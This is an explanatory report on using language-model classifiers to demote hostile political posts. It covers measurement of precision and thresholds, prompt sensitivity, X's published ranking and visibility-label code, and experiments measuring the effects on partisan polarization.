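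The threshold of four makes some kinds of post more likely to lose reach than others. Partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to occur together, so a post can reach four through hostility alone, without endorsing anything undemocratic. A courteous argument for ignoring an election result might get a yes only for undemocratic practices and undemocratic candidates, and would then keep its reach. Marta's post clearly fits partisan animosity and social distance. It would lose reach only if the model also answered yes to two categories that fit less clearly, such as distrust of people in general and opposition to cooperation.

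The 2024 paper reports a comparison with human labels only for the political filter. Three people labelled each of 300 posts, and the majority label was used. Of the posts the filter picked out, 92 percent were political, and it found 91 percent of the political posts. For the eight categories, Piccardi and colleagues rely on the earlier test by Jia and colleagues, which used ratings from 1 to 3 on Facebook posts. The 2024 paper used yes-or-no answers about posts on X, so agreement with human labels may be higher or lower than in that test.

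Newer models have replaced GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and may well follow a codebook more closely. A platform has to run its own comparison to measure the difference, because the figures above don't cover the newer models.

### Precision, recall and the base rate

A platform needs three measures other than agreement to know how many of the posts it demotes deserve it. Precision is the share of flagged posts that meet the definition. Recall is the share of posts meeting the definition that the model flags. The false positive rate is the share of posts not meeting the definition that the model flags. The best model in Majumdar and colleagues' Bluesky test had a false positive rate of only about 1.5 percent, yet almost half of its flags were wrong.

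A low false positive rate can still produce mostly wrong flags. Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts and 2 percent of them, or 20,000, are hostile. This share is the base rate. A model with 85 percent recall and a 3 percent false positive rate flags 17,000 of the hostile posts and misses 3,000. It also flags 3 percent of the other 980,000 posts, which is 29,400. Of its 46,400 flags, only about 37 percent are correct. The general formula is:

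precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If a third of the posts were hostile, the same model would have a precision of 93 percent. So a company that tests its model on a sample full of political quarrels will measure a higher precision than the model has across the whole platform.

A political filter like the one Piccardi and colleagues used raises the base rate. Suppose a fifth of the million posts are political and all the hostile posts are among them. The base rate is then 10 percent, the model wrongly flags 5,400 posts instead of 29,400, and its precision rises to 76 percent. This estimate is optimistic, because a model is most likely to mistake heated but acceptable political posts for hostile ones. The filter also misses some hostile posts. If it keeps 91 percent of the hostile posts, overall recall falls from 85 to about 77 percent.

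Estimating recall for a rare category requires a large random sample. A sample of 200 posts would contain about four hostile ones, which is too few. To find 100, people would have to label about 5,000 posts, and a measured recall of 85 percent would still have a margin of error of about seven points. People can label fewer posts by checking several hundred flagged posts to estimate precision, and then a larger random sample of unflagged posts to estimate how many hostile ones the model missed.

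### Choosing the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces wrong demotions but misses more of the hostile posts. The table continues the example of a million posts, with scores from 0 to 1. The row for 0.5 repeats the figures above, and the other rows are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Hostile posts flagged | Hostile posts missed | Other posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
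| 0.3 | 19,000 | 1,000 | 98,000 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 17,000 | 3,000 | 29,400 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 9,800 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 11,000 | 1,960 | 82% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lets 3,000 more hostile posts through and avoids wrongly demoting 19,600 others. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a wrong demotion is as bad as a missed hostile post, 0.9 is the best of the four thresholds because it produces the fewest mistakes. If a missed post is five times as bad, 0.7 is best. That ratio can't be calculated from the statistics, so the people responsible for the policy should set it and write it down.

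### Small changes in wording

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the wording of a policy affects a model's accuracy. The team, from Spotify, gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policy and 2,115 playlist requests that moderators had labelled for problems such as hate and self-harm. The model was most accurate when the policy had sections and bullet points, and least accurate when it was wordy.

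Two other versions of the prompt, one with changed punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.9 and 79.0 percent, but the model gave different answers to some of the same requests. A platform that looked only at overall accuracy would think the two prompts interchangeable, even though the choice between them would determine whether some authors lost reach.

When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy, accuracy rose on average, though unevenly across categories. Playlist requests are very different from political posts, so the size of these effects may differ for political posts.

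Palla and colleagues recommend testing many wordings of the prompt before launch. Neumann and colleagues also call for such tests, including tests of how a platform's prompt interacts with the developer's own instructions. A platform could score its test posts under five equivalent wordings and pick out the posts whose result changes. It could then leave those posts alone or send them to a human reviewer, since a demotion that depends on the prompt's punctuation is hard to defend to the post's author.

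Palla and colleagues also warn that staff may start writing the rules that models handle best. A rule that counts insults is easier to write than one that separates contempt from justified anger, and it will probably score better in tests even if it serves the policy worse.

### Quotation, irony and other languages

When a post on X quoted another post, Piccardi and colleagues added the quoted text after the word "Quoting". They also added the title and description of any linked article. Suppose someone quotes Marta's post and writes, "This is a cruel thing to say about your neighbours." The model receives both texts and is asked whether the message expresses partisan animosity. Because the question does not specify whose animosity counts, the critic could lose reach for Marta's words. Leaving out the quoted text would cause the opposite mistake, because "Exactly this!" above an insult would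 look harmless. The instructions should tell the model to judge the position of the person posting, and the test sample should include both posts that criticise what they quote and posts that endorse it.

Irony is harder because the clue is often outside the post. "Another proud day for the party of family values" could be praise or mockery. Palla and colleagues write that models often misread implicit cues that people easily understand, but they give no error rates. They suggest keeping a library of difficult cases, including satire and regional references, for testing prompts.

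Evidence on smaller languages is also limited. Neumann and colleagues mention weaker results outside English but give no figures. Meta's older civic classifier missed a much larger share of civic posts on Spanish-language Instagram than on English-language Facebook, though differences between the apps may explain part of the gap. Spanish is one of the world's largest languages, so results for smaller ones such as Slovene or Somali could be worse.

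Jia and colleagues add that a model that misreads how a community expresses feeling may fail to recognise antidemocratic speech from that community. Their test covered only American politics. A platform should have fluent speakers label a separate sample of posts in each language before it demotes anything in that language.

### Changes between model versions

The simplest way to test a model change is to run the same prompts on both models. Jia and colleagues did this with GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Agreement with people on the total score was similar, at 0.78 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for GPT-3.5. But agreement on partisan violence fell from 0.73 with GPT-4 to 0.36 with GPT-3.5, while agreement on biased evaluation of facts rose from 0.51 to 0.74. A platform that checked only the total would not notice that its scoring of partisan violence had changed.

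Companies can also change a model without announcing it. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models to reproduce Wikipedia passages on 421 social issues and recorded their refusals. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, as OpenAI had said it would. But GPT-4.1's refusals on passages related to Israel rose substantially in August 2025, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing passages about medication abortion. Dai and colleagues point to political events at the time but do not establish a cause.

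Repeating a passage is a different task from scoring a post, and refusal rates were low overall, from 1.2 to 3.9 percent depending on the model. Still, a model that starts refusing a political topic may return no score for posts about it, so the platform needs a rule for that case. Piccardi and colleagues had a similar problem with slow replies, and they recorded a category as absent if the reply took more than eight seconds. If a platform applied that rule to refusals, a model that refused to discuss abortion would exempt posts about abortion from demotion.

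A platform can avoid unannounced changes to the model by running its own copy. Neumann and colleagues mention one such model made for moderation, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a written policy and returns a decision with an explanation. Political language would still change, though, and a model trained before a campaign may not recognise an insult coined during it. The platform therefore needs to test the model on a fixed sample of posts to detect changes in the model, and on a fresh sample to detect changes in the posts.

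Palla and colleagues also propose logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it. For demotion, the log should also include the model version and the threshold, and each stored score should be linked to the log entry in effect when the model produced it. Piccardi and colleagues saved their scores and reused them when the same post appeared in another feed, which cut costs. A platform that did the same and then revised its prompt would rank old posts by the old rules and new posts by the new ones until it rescored the old posts.

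## Turning a score into lower reach

A hostility score has no effect until the platform connects it to the feed. The code for this may be only a few lines long, but it determines how much reach an author loses. Depending on that code, a post with a score of 0.8 can lose a few views or nearly all of them.

### Four ways to connect a score to the feed

Suppose Marta's post has a ranking score of 10 in one follower's feed. The seven other candidate posts score 14, 12, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 4, so hers ranks third. The language model has given her post a hostility score of 0.8, which the platform could use in four ways.

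| Rule | This follower's feed | Strangers' feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter: drop posts scoring above 0.7 | The post disappears | The post disappears |
| Cap: do not recommend posts scoring above 0.7 to non-followers | The post stays third | The post disappears |
| Multiplier: ranking score × (1 − 0.5 × hostility) | The score falls from 10 to 6, and the post ranks sixth | The score falls by 40 percent |
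| Fixed drop: move posts scoring above 0.7 down five places | The post ranks eighth, at the bottom | The post appears five places lower |

A platform can also subtract a penalty, as in the simplified feed formula earlier. With a weight of 5 on hostility, Marta's post loses 4 points and again ends up at 6. But a more popular post that is equally hostile, with a ranking score of 30, falls to 18 under the multiplier and only to 26 under subtraction. A platform that worries most about hostile posts with a large audience should therefore prefer the multiplier.

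If a post's ranking score is negative, though, multiplying it by 0.6 moves the post up. X avoids this, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to its code. When the predicted negative reactions to a post outweigh the positive ones, X squeezes the score into a narrow range just above zero before applying its multipliers.

Moving a post down a fixed number of places is the easiest rule to explain to its author, but a post that led the feed by a wide margin loses as many places as one that barely reached the top.

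Real feeds combine these rules. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, by codepointer, describes how X applies a multiplier to posts from accounts the user does not follow, with 0.7 as an example value. X also holds those posts to a stricter safety standard, which works as a cap.

### Cutoffs and gradual penalties

A cutoff at 0.7 can rank two posts very differently when their scores are nearly the same. If two posts start with 10 ranking points and the platform halves the points of every post above the cutoff, a post scored 0.69 keeps its 10 points and a post scored 0.71 falls to 5. Under the multiplier in the table, they fall to 6.55 and 6.45. A difference of 0.02 means very little, given that Palla and colleagues changed some of a model's answers by altering only the punctuation of its prompt.

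Cutoffs are common because they are simple. X's *Manage replies in realtime*, a guide for outside developers, explains how to build an app that hides replies to a user's posts. Grok checks each reply against a policy the developer wrote, and the app hides the reply if the confidence of the verdict crosses a threshold.

A gradual penalty has a different flaw. It also demotes posts that do not meet the definition. Suppose heated but acceptable political posts typically get a hostility score of 0.3 and recipes get 0.02. The multiplier takes 15 percent off the political posts and 1 percent off the recipes, so the platform slightly demotes politics as a topic when it meant to demote hostility. The platform also has no clear list of demoted posts, which makes it harder to notify authors or hear appeals.

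A ramp largely avoids both problems. The platform could apply no penalty to posts scoring up to 0.5, increase the penalty steadily above that, and halve the ranking score of posts at 0.9 or higher. Marta's post would fall to a ranking score of 6.25. Posts at 0.69 and 0.71 would fall to about 7.6 and 7.4, and the typical political post would not be penalized.

A ramp also reduces the harm from false positives. In the earlier example of a million posts, a threshold of 0.5 wrongly flagged 29,400 posts, and a hard filter at that threshold would hide them all. Under the ramp, the 19,600 of them that scored below 0.7 would lose at most a quarter of their ranking score.

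### Why a small drop can cost many views

X sorts candidate posts by score and shows only the top ones, up to a fixed number. If that number were 50, the post in 51st place would not appear in that feed, however close its score was to the 50th. A 1 percent penalty can therefore remove a post from one feed without affecting its views in another.

Among the posts that remain, those lower in the feed get fewer views because some readers stop scrolling before they reach them. If one reader in ten leaves at each post, 81 percent of readers reach third place and 59 percent reach sixth, so Marta's post would lose about 27 percent of its views if it moved from third to sixth.

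Resharing multiplies the loss. Suppose that at its original rank, each view leads on average to 0.9 further views because readers share the post. Each of those views leads to 0.9 more, and so on, which gives:

total views = initial views ÷ (1 − further views per view)

Without the penalty, 100 initial views grow to 1,000 because each view leads to an average of 0.9 more. If the penalty cuts the chance of a view by 27 percent in every feed, the initial views fall to 73 and each view leads to only 0.66 more. The total is then about 213, a drop of 79 percent.

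A post that people seldom share loses much less of its reach. If each view leads to only 0.2 further views, the same penalty cuts its total views by about 32 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a moderate penalty had such a large effect on the simulated network in the Knight First Amendment Institute's study. A platform therefore has to test a penalty on live feeds.

### X's published ranking code

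X is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, so it offers the best view of how a company connects scores to reach. Twitter released an earlier version in 2023. On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new system within a week and again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The code released on 20 January set out the steps behind the For You feed but not the weights on different kinds of engagement. The next major release, on 15 May, added a small working copy of the ranking model and Grox, a component that analyses the content of posts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that on 13 August X published what it called "the code that affects a post's visibility in the For You timeline". On the same day, X began testing a tool that shows users the visibility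 labels on their own posts. It changed the code several more times in November and early December.

X ranks the For You feed with Phoenix, an engagement model it adapted from Grok-1, an early version of its chatbot's language model. For each post, Phoenix estimates the probability of 15 actions, including liking, replying and reposting, as well as pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. X combines the estimates in a weighted sum.

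Phoenix can lower the reach of a political post because negative actions carry heavy weights. By early December 2026, a like reportedly counted for about 0.7 points and "not interested" for about −56. With those weights, a 1 percent chance that the reader will press "not interested" cancels a 79 percent chance of a like. X has made this penalty harsher since August, when the weight was about −43.

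Twitter's 2023 formula had a similar feature, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed it because users could teach the feed what they did not want. The effect on a political post depends on who dislikes it. If Phoenix predicts that a reader will reject a post by a supporter of Ana Ruiz, that reader is less likely to see it, while the supporter's allies may still see it near the top of their feeds. If one party's voters press the button more readily, the other party's posts will lose more reach.

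### From Grox's judgment to a visibility label

Grox evaluates posts themselves. Aras's *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* lists the fields that one Grox check returned in the May release. They include a quality score, a description, tags, topic categories and a "slop" score. Slop is slang for low-effort content, often written by AI. Another check scores replies from 0 to 3 and takes the surrounding conversation into account.

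According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, Grox can load information about the author, the author's recent posts and any safety labels X has already attached, in addition to a post's text. An earlier label could therefore influence Grox's judgment.

The fields alone do not show what happens to a post. X could use a topic category of "politics" to hide the post from people who have snoozed the subject, or to lower its reach for everyone. Aras could trace the fields only partway, because the May release did not show how X used all of them in the live feed.

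The August release showed more of this process. A model's judgment can lead X to attach a visibility label to a post. When a separate service assembles a feed, it reads the label and decides whether to show the post, applying stricter rules to posts from accounts the user does not follow. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, a label can also expire, or apply only in certain countries or to certain viewers. X can change what a label does without changing the model.

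Some labels change the ranking formula instead. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that if a post has the label for replies, its ranking ignores the replies Phoenix predicts. Meta similarly stopped counting predicted comments and shares for political posts, but X's rule depends on how a post seeks engagement rather than its topic. At least one switch for the rule is missing from the public code, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is active.

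### How the reply-spam flow works

Onyx Digital Intelligence, a project run by Clayton Bax, traced one complete path from judgment to lower reach in the version of the code dated 13 August. The path concerns coordinated spam in replies and has four steps.

1. X checks whether the reply is eligible. The author of the post that started the thread must have at least 1,000 followers, and the reply must be at least two levels down. X skips replies by Grok, by accounts with a high internal reputation score, and by accounts with a grey badge, which marks governments, officials and international organisations.
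2. A language model receives the thread with its posts numbered, and returns the numbers of those it takes for coordinated spam.
3. Three fixed rules can veto the result. X discards it if the newest reply is not on the list, if the thread's author has already replied to the person who wrote that reply, or if the list contains only one post.
4. If the result survives, X sets the ranking score of the flagged replies to 0 and attaches a label called RiskyHighVizReply.

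The vetoes limit the damage a single mistake can do. They prevent the model from demoting a lone reply, however high the model's confidence, or a newcomer whom the thread's author has already answered. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* supports this arrangement, in which ordinary code makes the final decision on the model's proposals.

The exemptions are harder to defend. Before attaching the label, X checks again for a high reputation score or a grey badge, and skips the label if the author has either. It still writes the score of 0, so an exempt author further up a thread in which the model has flagged several posts can get the score without the label.

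This could happen more easily on a second path, where a version of Grok scores replies from 0 to 3 in threads where the original author or the person being answered has more than 15,000 followers. A 0 triggers the label. This path does not screen out exempt accounts at the start, so an official's reply could drop to the bottom of a thread without a label. X's tool for users displays labels, so it would show nothing. Bax does not know how often this happens, and nobody outside X can confirm that the live system matches the published code.

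The flow targets spam, but political campaigns can resemble it. Suppose a dozen volunteers post "Save the night buses!" in a thread under the mayor's announcement. The model's instructions, which X has not published, largely determine whether it treats them as coordinated spammers or as citizens with a shared cause. The mayor may have a grey badge that the volunteers lack. The flow never examines replies to Marta, who has only 400 followers.

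X has since relaxed some related rules. In late November, it reportedly stopped automatically labeling replies as hasty, AI-written or meaningless when they come from people the original post mentioned by name. In early December, X extended this exemption to people who answer a reply to their own post.

A platform that wanted to demote hostile political posts could use the same vetoes. It could discard a flag if the model gave different answers under two wordings of the policy, or if the post mainly quoted someone else's insult. It should not adopt the exemption for officials, because their hostile posts often reach the most people.

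### Whether X demotes political posts

Readers of the released code have not described any rule that lowers a post's rank because a model judged it political. X also says in *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited* that it does not limit content "based on an individual's views or opinions". However, X may limit posts it considers "low quality", a term the page does not define, and the instructions behind Grox's quality and slop scores are not public. The code therefore gives no sign of a penalty for political content, but it does not rule out that a quality score lowers the reach of some political posts.

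One released rule does limit politicians. On 16 August 2026, the first day of Brazil's official election campaign, X switched on Brazil2026ElectionFilter, according to The Brazilian Report. The filter keeps posts from candidates' registered accounts out of the For You feeds of people who do not follow them. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court requires recommender systems to do this. The requirement is meant to reduce the chance that companies' algorithms will treat candidates unequally, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo* (2026).

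Sarah B. Rogers, a senior US State Department official, called the filter censorship. Renata Gil, a judge who directs the court's international affairs, replied that the court had not asked X to remove any posts, only to stop recommending them to people who did not follow the candidate.

The Brazilian filter is a cap applied to a list of accounts, and it does not use a language model. If Ana Ruiz were a candidate there, it would stop X recommending her holiday photos to people who don't follow her but would not limit her supporter's campaign post. Candidates may still buy advertising, but she would have few other ways to reach new voters, so the filter would hurt her more than a rival with two million followers.

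Even a list of accounts proved hard to apply. X had to update its algorithm in late August after breaking the rule. The court then gave it 24 hours to explain its handling of more than 1,500 candidate accounts, according to the OECD's *Brazilian Electoral Court Demands X Explain Algorithmic Bias in Candidate Recommendations* (2026). The OECD's AI-written summary contradicts itself, describing the problem both as the exclusion of those accounts and as a failure to exclude candidates completely. By 31 August X was asking the court to suspend the rule, citing gaps in it, according to Jornal de Brasília's *X aponta lacunas em regra do TSE sobre exclusão de candidatos* (2026).

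Two other rules could affect political posts without mentioning politics. X reportedly has a label for insults aimed at people, which keeps a post out of the For You feeds of people who don't follow the author. Marta's post might get this label. Because the label depends on a post's manner, it would also cover an insult to a football referee.

The other rule was in the code in early December but switched off. It would cut a post's score by 70 percent in the feeds of non-followers if the post drew more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity". Like any cutoff, the rule can treat similar posts very differently, so a post with 6.9 reposts per hundred likes would keep a score of 10 and one with 7.1 would fall to 3. It also measures users' behaviour instead of the post's content. The food bank's appeal for donations could easily have its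 score cut, because people tend to repost such appeals and click their links.

### What X withholds and what researchers conclude

X left out the prompts for Grox's models "to reduce gameability of the system", according to a comment in the code. The concern is reasonable, since spammers who knew the exact instructions could write around them, and the Knight First Amendment Institute raised the same risk about Twitter's 2023 release. But the prompts are also where X would define slop, quality or coordinated spam, so readers can't see why a reply would get a score of 0, which sends it to the bottom.

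X also withheld the version of Phoenix that ranks real feeds. The copy it published in May is smaller, with only two layers (the stacked stages of calculation in a neural network). *What's missing*, an unsigned guide to the August release, reports that X replaced several severity cutoffs with the placeholder 9.99 and left out some rule files. Aras found that outsiders could not build the feed-assembly program from the May release because it lacked a required module.

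Researchers criticized the January release. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that it was "redacted" and gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for oversight (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks, said that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may stay biased regardless of the rules around it.

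X has since answered part of this criticism. Twitter's 2023 release had listed the weights, with a reply counting as much as 27 retweets. X held back the new weights in January "for security reasons", then published them in August. Researchers can now also run a small model. They don't have the training data or the production model, so Thickstun's main objection still applies.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, argues that the new design makes published code less informative. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he writes that anyone could read the political preferences in earlier versions, whereas a trained model can hold such preferences in its weights. He says Phoenix learned that posts that provoke strong reactions are interesting, and that populist and right-wing accounts draw a disproportionate share of those reactions.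 He offers no measurements of the feed to support this, and the code is not enough to confirm or refute it. The European Commission has been examining X's recommender system since January 2026.

The published code is more useful for finding explicit rules. Bax found the exemption for government accounts and the follower threshold by reading the code, though X had mentioned neither in its announcement. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, X's head of product said its engineers would consider changes submitted by the public. Outsiders could propose deleting the exemption, but they can't propose a fairer definition of coordinated spam while the prompt remains secret.

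## What demotion does to readers and to the platform

Outsiders can learn from X's published code how a platform lowers a post's reach, but not whether doing so makes readers better off. To find that out, someone has to change the feed for one randomly chosen group, leave it alone for another and compare the two. Platforms can do this whenever they like, and outside researchers can now do it too, with browser extensions that rearrange a feed before the reader sees it.

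Most of these experiments measure how people feel about the other party, usually with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks for a rating from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Political scientists call hostility toward the other party affective polarization.

### A prepared feed

In their first experiment, Jia and colleagues used a feed they had built themselves and assigned each of 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans to one of seven conditions. Three feeds used human ratings made with the codebook described earlier. One moved hostile and antidemocratic posts down, one put warnings on them, and one replaced them with other posts. Three more feeds copied familiar designs, which ranked posts by engagement, showed the newest first, or balanced left and right. The last group saw no feed.

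Compared with the engagement feed, down-ranking reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations and replacement reduced it by 0.20. With an effect of 0.25, a typical person in the down-ranking group felt less animosity than about 60 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, the figure would be 50 percent. Participants did not engage less or rate their experience lower, and they did not see down-ranking or replacement as a threat to free speech.

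A later experiment with 558 people replaced the human ratings with GPT-4's, and down-ranking again had an effect of 0.25. So the model's imperfect agreement with human raters did not noticeably weaken the result. But these participants read a feed that researchers had prepared, with posts from authors they had not chosen to follow.

### Ten days on X

Piccardi and colleagues moved the test to people's own accounts. In July and August 2024 they recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds contained at least 5 percent political posts. Participants installed the extension, agreed to use X on the web rather than in the app, and received $20 at the end. They knew the extension would change their feeds but not in which direction, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. In all, 1,256 people finished.

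The team ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. The extension only recorded what people saw for three days, then changed the treatment groups' feeds for seven. In the reduced-exposure experiment, it pushed down every post the language model flagged as hostile or antidemocratic. In the increased-exposure experiment, it inserted flagged posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning. The control groups kept X's own ranking.

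The table gives the results from the 2024 version of the paper. Each effect is the difference between a treatment group and its control group.

| | Reduced exposure | Increased exposure |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per person per day | 85 down (median 22) | 11 up (median 5) |
| Flagged posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
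| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |
| Minutes on X per day, treatment and control | 42.2 and 46.8 | 41.3 and 44.4 |

The effects on warmth, anger and sadness are all statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. The differences in minutes are not statistically significant.

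The demotion was much harsher than the word suggests. The extension multiplied a flagged post's position in the feed by its score and by ten, then moved the post down that many places. If Marta's post stood third and scored four, it would drop 120 places, but the median participant saw only 94 posts a day. Jia, who also worked on this study, said in Northeastern Global News' *New research reveals algorithms’ hidden political power* that the team had removed nothing, because removal might raise concerns about censorship. Marta's post would have stayed in the feed, but most participants would never have scrolled far enough to find it. A platform that halved the ranking score of such posts should expect a smaller effect on readers.

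The two experiments had similar effects even though one hid nearly all the flagged posts and the other added only about eleven a day. The margins of error are wide, so the similarity may be a coincidence. It may also be because the inserted posts came from the 100 highest-scoring posts available and were probably more hostile than the average flagged post. If the most hostile posts cause most of the harm, a platform could demote far fewer posts and get much the same benefit, but nobody has tested this.

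The extension placed some survey questions in the feed, directly after the spot where a flagged post stood or would have stood without the treatment. In the reduced-exposure experiment, people in the control group had often just scrolled past an insult when the question appeared, unlike people in the treatment group. This comparison captures an immediate reaction, which may explain why the effect on warmth was larger in the feed than in the survey the next day. The changes in anger and sadness did not appear in the later survey, and feelings of calm and excitement did not change in either survey.

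Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between Democrats and Republicans. This is limited evidence that the effects were equal, because only 425 participants were Republicans, and an experiment that can just detect a two-point shift across the whole sample cannot detect a moderate gap between two parts of it. The team also asked about the seven other attitudes in the codebook, including support for partisan violence, and found no significant change in any of them after correcting for the number of tests.

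The experiment does not establish why readers warmed to the other party. Pushing down hostile political posts also reduces the amount of politics in the feed, and there was no comparison group in which an equal number of polite political posts were pushed down. Some of the benefit may therefore come from seeing less politics rather than less hostility.

### What two points means

Someone who rated the other party at 20 out of 100 would now rate it at 22. Piccardi and colleagues say this change is about as large as three years of the slow rise in partisan hostility in the United States. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) repeats the comparison, citing three years of change in attitudes among the general US population.

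Two points in three years is about 0.7 points a year. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses a rate of 0.6 points a year over four decades. Because the yearly change is so small, almost any effect that an experiment can detect will equal several years of it. At 0.7 points a year, the 95 percent confidence interval for the reduced-exposure group, 0.15 to 4.06 points, is equivalent to anything from under three months to almost six years of change.

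The comparison is also between a lasting change in a whole country and volunteers' survey answers on the day after an experiment. If the effect faded within a month, it would not have reversed any of that change. A second week would not necessarily bring another three years' worth, either. The participants were committed partisans with political feeds, in the middle of a campaign, soon after Joe Biden withdrew and a gunman shot at Donald Trump. They may have been easier to move than the general population.

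Other attempts to reduce polarization are a better comparison. A review that Stray and colleagues cite found an average reduction of 5.4 points, mostly from one-off exercises such as watching a video or talking with someone from the other side. Demotion has less than half that effect, but the effects of those exercises tend to wear off, while a platform could keep a ranking rule in place for years.

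Warmth is also only a proxy for what people worry about. Someone may dislike the other party a little less and still vote, argue and share posts exactly as before.

### Six months on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran a much larger, six-month experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 Americans around the 2024 election. One group kept its normal feeds, while the team's extension reranked the feeds of five other groups, each in a different way. The team had chosen three of the five new rankings through a competition among researchers.

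Only one of the five rankings explicitly demoted posts. It used classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study, to lower posts with insults, moral outrage or attacks on a group and to raise posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning. A second ranking only raised posts with the good qualities. A third added news from 95 outlets with varied politics, and the other two replaced political posts with ones that crossed party lines.

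Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. By the measure used for the prepared feeds, that moves a typical person from the 50th to the 51st percentile. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points. The researchers call this similar to the 2.1 points on X, but the two figures measure different things. Part of the 1.5-point change came from participants cooling toward their own party, so their warmth toward the other party rose by less than 1.5 points.

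The ranking that lowered insults reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news reduced it by 0.044. The estimates for the other three changes were also in the direction of less polarization, but none was statistically significant. One of these three raised constructive posts without lowering hostile ones, which suggests that demotion contributes to the reduction. But the difference between that ranking and the one that lowered insults was too small to distinguish from chance.

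Most of the other results were null, including those for well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, and beliefs about how much the other side supports violence. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, also reports that the surveys inside the feed showed no effects, whereas on X those surveys had given the clearest results.

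Even the study's positive finding calls for caution. The team chose ten main outcomes in advance. If none of the feeds had any effect, ten independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would still produce at least one apparent effect about 40 percent of the time, and the result for polarization only just met the 5 percent threshold. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey. People left at similar rates in every group, so the comparison between groups is probably fair, but it describes only the minority who stayed.

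Earlier experiments that researchers ran with Meta on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on polarization from switching users to newest-first feeds, limiting reshared posts, or showing fewer posts from sources that shared the user's politics. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, suggests an explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. He argues that changing which side people hear from often does little, while reducing hostility has a measurable effect. This would favour demoting posts for their tone rather than their source, but the experiments also differed in platform, year and method, so they don't show why their results differed.

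### Eight weeks on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so William Brady of Northwestern University and his colleagues could test rankings there without an extension. They published the results in *Nature* in May 2026, and Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes the design. The team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed the newest posts first. The third gave less prominence to people who post extremely often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive discussion more likely to appear.

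The engagement feed showed users roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than the newest-first feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more afterwards. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Compared with the engagement feed, the third feed showed people less toxic and outraged content and gave them a more accurate idea of what others found acceptable. After the election, its users said they enjoyed Bluesky more.

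These results concern what people believed about others, not how warmly they felt toward the other party. The third feed combined a rule about posts with a rule about accounts, so the experiment does not show whether demoting toxic posts produced the benefit. The account rule would reduce the reach of a volunteer who posted forty polite messages a day for Ana Ruiz. Bluesky's users also lean left. None of the feeds significantly changed how much people posted, liked or shared.

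### What it costs the platform

The studies disagree about whether people use a platform less when they see less hostility on it. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues report no significant effect on time, visits, likes or reposts. People whose feeds ranked hostile posts lower did spend about 10 percent less time on X than the control group, but the study was too small to show whether that gap was real.

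According to ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart*, which covers the version published in *Science*, people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder, covering the same version, also reports less time and fewer likes. ScienceBlog interprets the drop in use as a sign that anger keeps people scrolling. The 2024 figures only partly support that, because the group that saw more hostile posts also spent slightly less time on X than its control group.

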